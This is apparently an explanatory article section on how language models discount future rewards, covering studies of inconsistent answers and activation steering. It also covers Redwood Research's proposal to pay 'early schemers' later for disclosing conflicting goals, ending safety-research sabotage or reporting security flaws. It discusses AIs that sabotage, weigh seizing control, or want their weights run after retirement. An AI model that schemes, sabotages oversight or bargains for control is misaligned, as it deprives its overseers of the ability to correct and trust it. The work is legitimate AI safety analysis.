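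Many models answer too inconsistently for any curve to fit their answers. Mazeika and colleagues left such models out of their main analysis. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose.

Answers also depend on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The models were told to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and xAI's Grok-3 mini adjusted their answers nearly as much as the test allowed. Those two also chose later rewards when told to act as an AI or a finance minister, and earlier ones when told to imagine a disaster. Some models gave the same answer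 in every trial, while GPT-4o's answers were scattered. The test could not register a discount factor above 0.95, so it could not distinguish a patient agent from an extremely patient one.

Some choices that look like odd time preferences are failures of reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

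Even consistent answers might not predict how a model would act. The models receive no money, and they were trained on many human answers to similar questions. Answers to questions about money also depend on more than patience. If banks lend and pay interest at 5%, even an impatient person should choose $1,060 next year over $1,000 today, because she can borrow more than $1,000 today against the later payment. Human choices in these studies sometimes have real payoffs, but Tannira and Bettencourt report that measured discount rates still only weakly predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A more informative test would offer an agent that was trying to finish a task the choice between some computing time now and more later.

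Developers may also be able to change a model's time preference directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to a Qwen model's internal activity, which raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger signals made the model's writing worse. The signal changed what the model wrote, but it is unknown whether it would change what an agent does over months of work.

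### Paying AIs later

If an AI doesn't discount the future heavily, humans can offer to pay it later for cooperating now. Redwood Research proposes such deals with early schemers. The AI might reveal that its goals conflict with human ones, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security flaws. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation that served the AI's interests, within limits that kept people safe. Trustees would invest most of the money until the world was stable and people had better tools to check, from stored records, whether the AI had kept the deal.

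Suppose that cooperating costs the AI something worth 1 to it today and that the payment would come in ten years.

| AI's yearly discount factor | Payment needed if humans are certain to pay | Payment needed if they have a 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

If the money is invested at a return of 5% a year, an AI with a δ above about 0.95 would lose nothing by waiting. But no realistic payment would be enough for an AI with a δ of 0.5.

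The discount factor in the table need not include the risk of replacement, because the foundation could support a cause the AI cared about, or run its stored weights, long after the AI was retired. Deferred payment can therefore help counter the motive to seize control described above. In that example, if humans promised to keep providing about 1.1 per period towards the AI's goals after replacing it, trade would again be worth as much to the AI as seizing control. If the AI thought there was only a 50% chance that humans would keep the promise, they would have to offer about 2.3.

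How much humans must offer an AI therefore depends largely on whether it trusts them to keep their promises. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue, so Redwood Research wants trustees who could enforce contracts for the AI. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for humans, because by default it forgets the conversation while they keep whatever it revealed. Humans could build a record of good faith by making small payments promptly. Anthropic has taken a modest step of this kind by keeping Opus 3 available to paying users after its retirement and by giving it a newsletter after it asked for somewhere to share its reflections.

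Early schemers have reason to accept the offer because their alternatives are poor. Redwood Research defines them as having no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and these schemers expect more capable models to make them obsolete. A stronger AI that always wanted more resources would probably ignore the offer and try to take over. To change its mind, humans might have to promise it a substantial share of control over the future, plus extra to offset the risk that they would not deliver.
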